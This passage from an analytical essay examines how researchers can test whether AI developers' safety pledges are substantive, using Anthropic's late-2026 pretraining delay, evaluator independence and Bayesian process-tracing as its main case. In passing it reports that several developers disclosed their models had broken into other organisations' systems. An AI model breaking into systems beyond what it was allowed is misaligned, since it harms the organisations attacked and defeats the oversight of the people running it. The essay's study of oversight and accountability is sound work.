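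Developers still choose their evaluators, a weakness the Gujarat experiment avoided by assigning auditors at random. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges objects that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

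An evaluator that refuses payment may still soften its criticism, because it needs developers' permission to keep studying unreleased models. Researchers can look for signs of this by comparing the evaluator's conclusions with those the developer wanted.

METR's record at Anthropic is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR says it had received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for that assessment. Despite this criticism, Anthropic gave METR much greater access in August.

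METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A captive evaluator would be unlikely to publish either criticism. Researchers still can't see what METR decided not to write, so this evidence weakens Gyges' objection but doesn't refute it.

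### Voluntary assessments and required audits

An auditor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system covered 95 per cent of internal agent use in October, but would find it much harder to confirm that the remaining risk was acceptable. Cotra therefore wants companies to disclose the underlying evidence so that other researchers can help develop standards.

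Broad wording also makes a promise easier to keep. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. OpenAI presented its pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord, which thezvi considers plausible. A tracker should list this promise separately from Altman's, since otherwise OpenAI could get credit for Altman's harder promise by meeting this easier one.

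Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny just by not inviting outside testers or auditors. Researchers should still ask the same eight questions about these audits, including whether a bad result could delay a release.

At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over its access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but its published terms give it no power to delay a release. Researchers could record every critical finding and check whether the developer fixed the problem, postponed the next model or carried on as planned. If a developer repeatedly gives evaluators access but ignores their findings, the access has not changed the conduct they were invited to examine.

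## How can a response be judged when there are only a few companies?

Difference-in-differences requires a comparison group of companies that did not face the pressure, and almost none of the developers of the most advanced AI models fit that description. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Chance is also hard to rule out in such a small group. If campaigners target one of the four and it then slows down the most, there was a one-in-four chance of that result even if the campaign had no effect.

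Political scientists who study a single war or revolution face the same problem. Many use process tracing, which means searching one case closely for clues that fit one explanation better than another. The method suits Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model, would wait before using new models to help build their successors, and was moving technical staff to safety work.

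### Clues that must be there and clues that would be surprising

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out the standard tests in 1997. In a hoop test, researchers look for something that must be there if the explanation is true. If the clothing company enforces its ban on locked exits, it must have told its factories about the ban. If it never did, researchers can drop the explanation. Evidence that it did proves little, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have told them too.

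A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true. For example, the clothing company might cancel its biggest supplier's contract over a locked exit and pay more for its clothes as a result, which a company that only wanted publicity would rarely do. But a company that enforces its ban may never need to do this, so failing the test weakens the explanation without eliminating it, as BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, points out.

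Weaker clues, such as a sincere-sounding speech, are called straws in the wind. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but evaluators rarely have evidence strong enough for one.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, emphasises careful description and the order of events. If the clothing company ordered new door alarms in March, a campaign that began in May can't be the reason.

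### How much should each clue count?

The tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, as Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes. That logic gives a rule for changing one's mind:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the response is substantive / probability if it is symbolic)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 3 that a response is substantive, a 25 per cent chance. Suppose also that an announcement has a probability of 0.8 if the response is substantive and 0.4 if it is symbolic. The ratio is 2, so an announcement raises the odds to 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. A costly act that an outsider has verified might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10. If the researcher then also observes such an act, the odds rise to 20 to 3, or 87 per cent.

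The same rule shows what missing evidence is worth. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Test | Probability if substantive | Probability if symbolic | Passing multiplies the odds by | Failing multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (an announcement) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun (a costly, verified act) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.53 |
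| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.02 |

Researchers can multiply two ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make the other more likely among substantive responses or among symbolic ones. Dozens of news outlets reported Anthropic's delay, but all relied on the same essay by its chief executive. A reader who counted ten of these stories as separate announcements would multiply the odds by 1,024 instead of 2.

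### What would confirm each claim?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's steps a start towards following the rules he wants Congress to adopt. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved "dozens" of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It also held back the general release of some new models.

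| Claim | Record that would confirm it | Who holds the record | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | A schedule written before the decision, and logs of the first training jobs | Anthropic; METR's embedded team could ask for them | The schedule now, the logs from January 2027 |
| New models wait 14 days | A log of every job that used the model, with its purpose | Anthropic; an evaluator could sample it | Two weeks after the next such model |
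| Staff move to safety work | Dated team lists and a description of each person's work | Anthropic; online profiles show part of it | Now, and again in mid-2027 |
| Some models stay off general release | Release dates, and tests of the filters against misuse | The public has the dates, Anthropic most of the tests | At each release |

The schedule matters because a gap between training runs can look like a delay. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. A schedule with a November start would be a hoop test for the company's account. Evidence that Anthropic had the chips and data ready in November, but used the chips for safety work or left them idle, would come close to a smoking gun.

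The schedule would also show how long the delay is. A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January can't have begun before 20 November. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be nearly nine weeks. If it had planned to start on 20 November, only ten days had passed when Amodei announced the delay, so most of it was still a promise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would offset part of the delay.

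The 14-day wait is easier to fake and probably less disruptive to keep, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Safety and security work is exempt, so someone has to decide which projects qualify. Anthropic should also say whether the 14 days begin when pretraining ends or when the finished model is ready, because staff might use an earlier checkpoint in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a customer, objects that Amodei did not say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log.

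The staff moves could be the company's biggest sacrifice. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, so 100 people are about 2 per cent of its workforce. But they would nearly double the safety staff if Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 were right. The employees who had already moved came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and the next group includes some senior technical leaders. Taking such people off their old work is a bigger sacrifice than hiring newcomers for safety projects or changing job titles.

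However, the delay and the staff moves are not independent evidence. If the "delay" is just a gap between training runs, pretraining engineers have less to do until January, and the company can lend them to other teams without losing much pretraining work. Suppose staff moves normally have a probability of 0.6 if the response is substantive and 0.2 if it is symbolic, a ratio of 3. If the gap raises the second probability to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.2. Checking the team lists again in mid-2027 would show whether the engineers stayed on their new teams after pretraining began.

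### Which came first?

The order of events rules out some explanations. Anthropic's October prospectus appears to describe the same training delay. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote there that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares |
| July | Employees' letter |
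| 21 July to 18 September | Four developers disclose break-ins by their models |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| 26 October | Prospectus discloses the delay |
| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay, the 14-day wait and the staff moves |

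Anthropic decided on the delay by 26 October, so neither METR's published report nor the share price after the listing can have caused it. Both could still have influenced the decision to publicise the delay in November. Anthropic may also have decided on the 14-day wait and the staff moves later, so researchers need a separate date for each decision.

Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. But the prospectus shows that Amodei was announcing an old decision. A reader who had already counted the disclosure in October should give the same claim little additional weight in November.

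### What else could have caused it?

Even if every record confirms that Anthropic changed its conduct, the change may not have been a response to outside pressure. Each rival cause should have left different traces:

| Possible cause | What the records should show if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter of July 2026 | Managers discussed the letter before deciding, and the steps resemble what it asked for |
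| The summer's security incidents | The new safeguards address weaknesses that the incidents exposed |
| Expected regulation | Policy staff helped to choose the steps, which resemble likely legal requirements |
| The stock-market listing | Bankers or investor-relations staff influenced the decision or its timing |
| Technical problems | Late chips, unfinished data or failed trial runs before the decision |

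More than one of these causes may have contributed. An incident might have prompted employees to write, and the letter might then have persuaded managers to act. The odds formula compares two explanations that can't both be true, so researchers should judge separately whether each cause contributed.

The employees' letter is a plausible source of pressure because AI developers compete for a small number of skilled people. Amodei wrote that other companies become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. The letter probably came before the decision, but so did the security incidents and the call for an industry slowdown. Without internal records, a researcher can't tell how much the letter contributed.

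Amodei denied that the delay was caused by any safety or security incident, or by credible concern that one had occurred. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". An earlier incident could still have influenced the decision less directly. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, and this may have changed what its managers considered an adequate standard.

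Anthropic would also have a reason to protect its model weights even if nobody had criticised it, because a thief could copy its main product. Tech Trenches' account of the prospectus mentions only this reason for the delay, whereas Amodei's essay also gives alignment as a reason. The difference may reflect what each audience cares about, or Anthropic may have added alignment as a goal later. A dated internal plan would show which explanation is correct.

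The listing created pressure in both directions. In September The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reported that Anthropic was considering a release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while some investors were reconsidering its lead. A company that cared only about selling shares would be less likely to slow down at such a time. But a model pretrained in November would not have become a product before the listing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before trading began, so investors saw new products arrive as usual.

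No public evidence points to a technical problem. But a company would have reason to keep one private, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that there isn't one. METR's embedded team is better placed than outsiders to find out.

### How strong is the critics' case?

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings always seem to arrive close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's September essay came ten days before Opus 5.5, and the November essay came eleven days after the listing. But such events were so frequent that a coincidence was likely. Of the 91 days from September to November, 70 fell within eleven days of Opus 5.5, the public prospectus, the November releases or the listing, so an essay published on a random day would have had a 77 per cent chance of falling that close to one of them. Even if a company that timed its essays for publicity always chose such a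 day, it would be only 1.3 times as likely to publish on one as a company that chose its dates at random.

The rise in Anthropic's shares is also weak evidence. They closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the rise came as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see six weeks as a cost. But it also reports that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and investors could have read about the delay in October.

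The critics' evidence on regulation is stronger. Tech Trenches reports that in October Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if it could show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. But in his November essay, Amodei called for regulators who could block dangerous models and for states to remain free to go further. He may have changed his mind, and an Anthropic policy lead had promised within days to revise the part about state rules. The next bill the company supports will be better evidence of what it wants than the draft or the essay.

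A researcher also needs an initial estimate of how likely a company's response is to be substantive, and Anthropic's record gives reasons for both trust and doubt. In February 2025 it spent almost a week testing whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons, and delayed the release despite strong competition, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 without fully keeping a 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards first, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

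### Writing the tests down before January

Without a written test, cynics and supporters can both interpret any result as support for their view. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January, cynics can say the six-week delay was too short to matter, while supporters can say the company kept its word. If the delay lasts until March, cynics can attribute it to a technical fault and supporters can credit the company's caution.

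A researcher could write these rules in December:

- If an outsider with access to the logs finds that pretraining began in November, the company fails a hoop test.
- If an outsider confirms the original schedule, the January start and the fact that the reserved chips did not go to another large training run, the company passes a smoking-gun test.
- If nobody outside has confirmed this by 30 June 2027, the researcher records that the delay remains unverified.
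- If Anthropic extends the delay, the researcher waits for the new start date and asks which safety standard the company had not yet met.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. The company should therefore write down its "higher standard" before January and show it to an evaluator. Otherwise it can end the delay whenever it likes and declare that it has met the standard.

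Two readers can agree on these rules even if they trust Anthropic to very different degrees. Using the invented probabilities from earlier, suppose a sceptic starts with a 10 per cent chance that the response is substantive and a supporter with 75 per cent:

| After the announcement | Both multiply their odds by | Sceptic | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider verifies a costly delay | 20 | 69% | 98% |
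| No outsider verifies it by the deadline | 1.05 | 10% | 76% |
| An outsider finds that pretraining began in November | 0.08 | 1% | 19% |

The sceptic has to take a verified delay seriously, and the supporter has to give up most of their confidence if the logs are inconsistent with the company's account. If no outsider confirms the delay, both return almost to their original views, because the lack of confirmation reverses nearly all of the change the announcement made to them.
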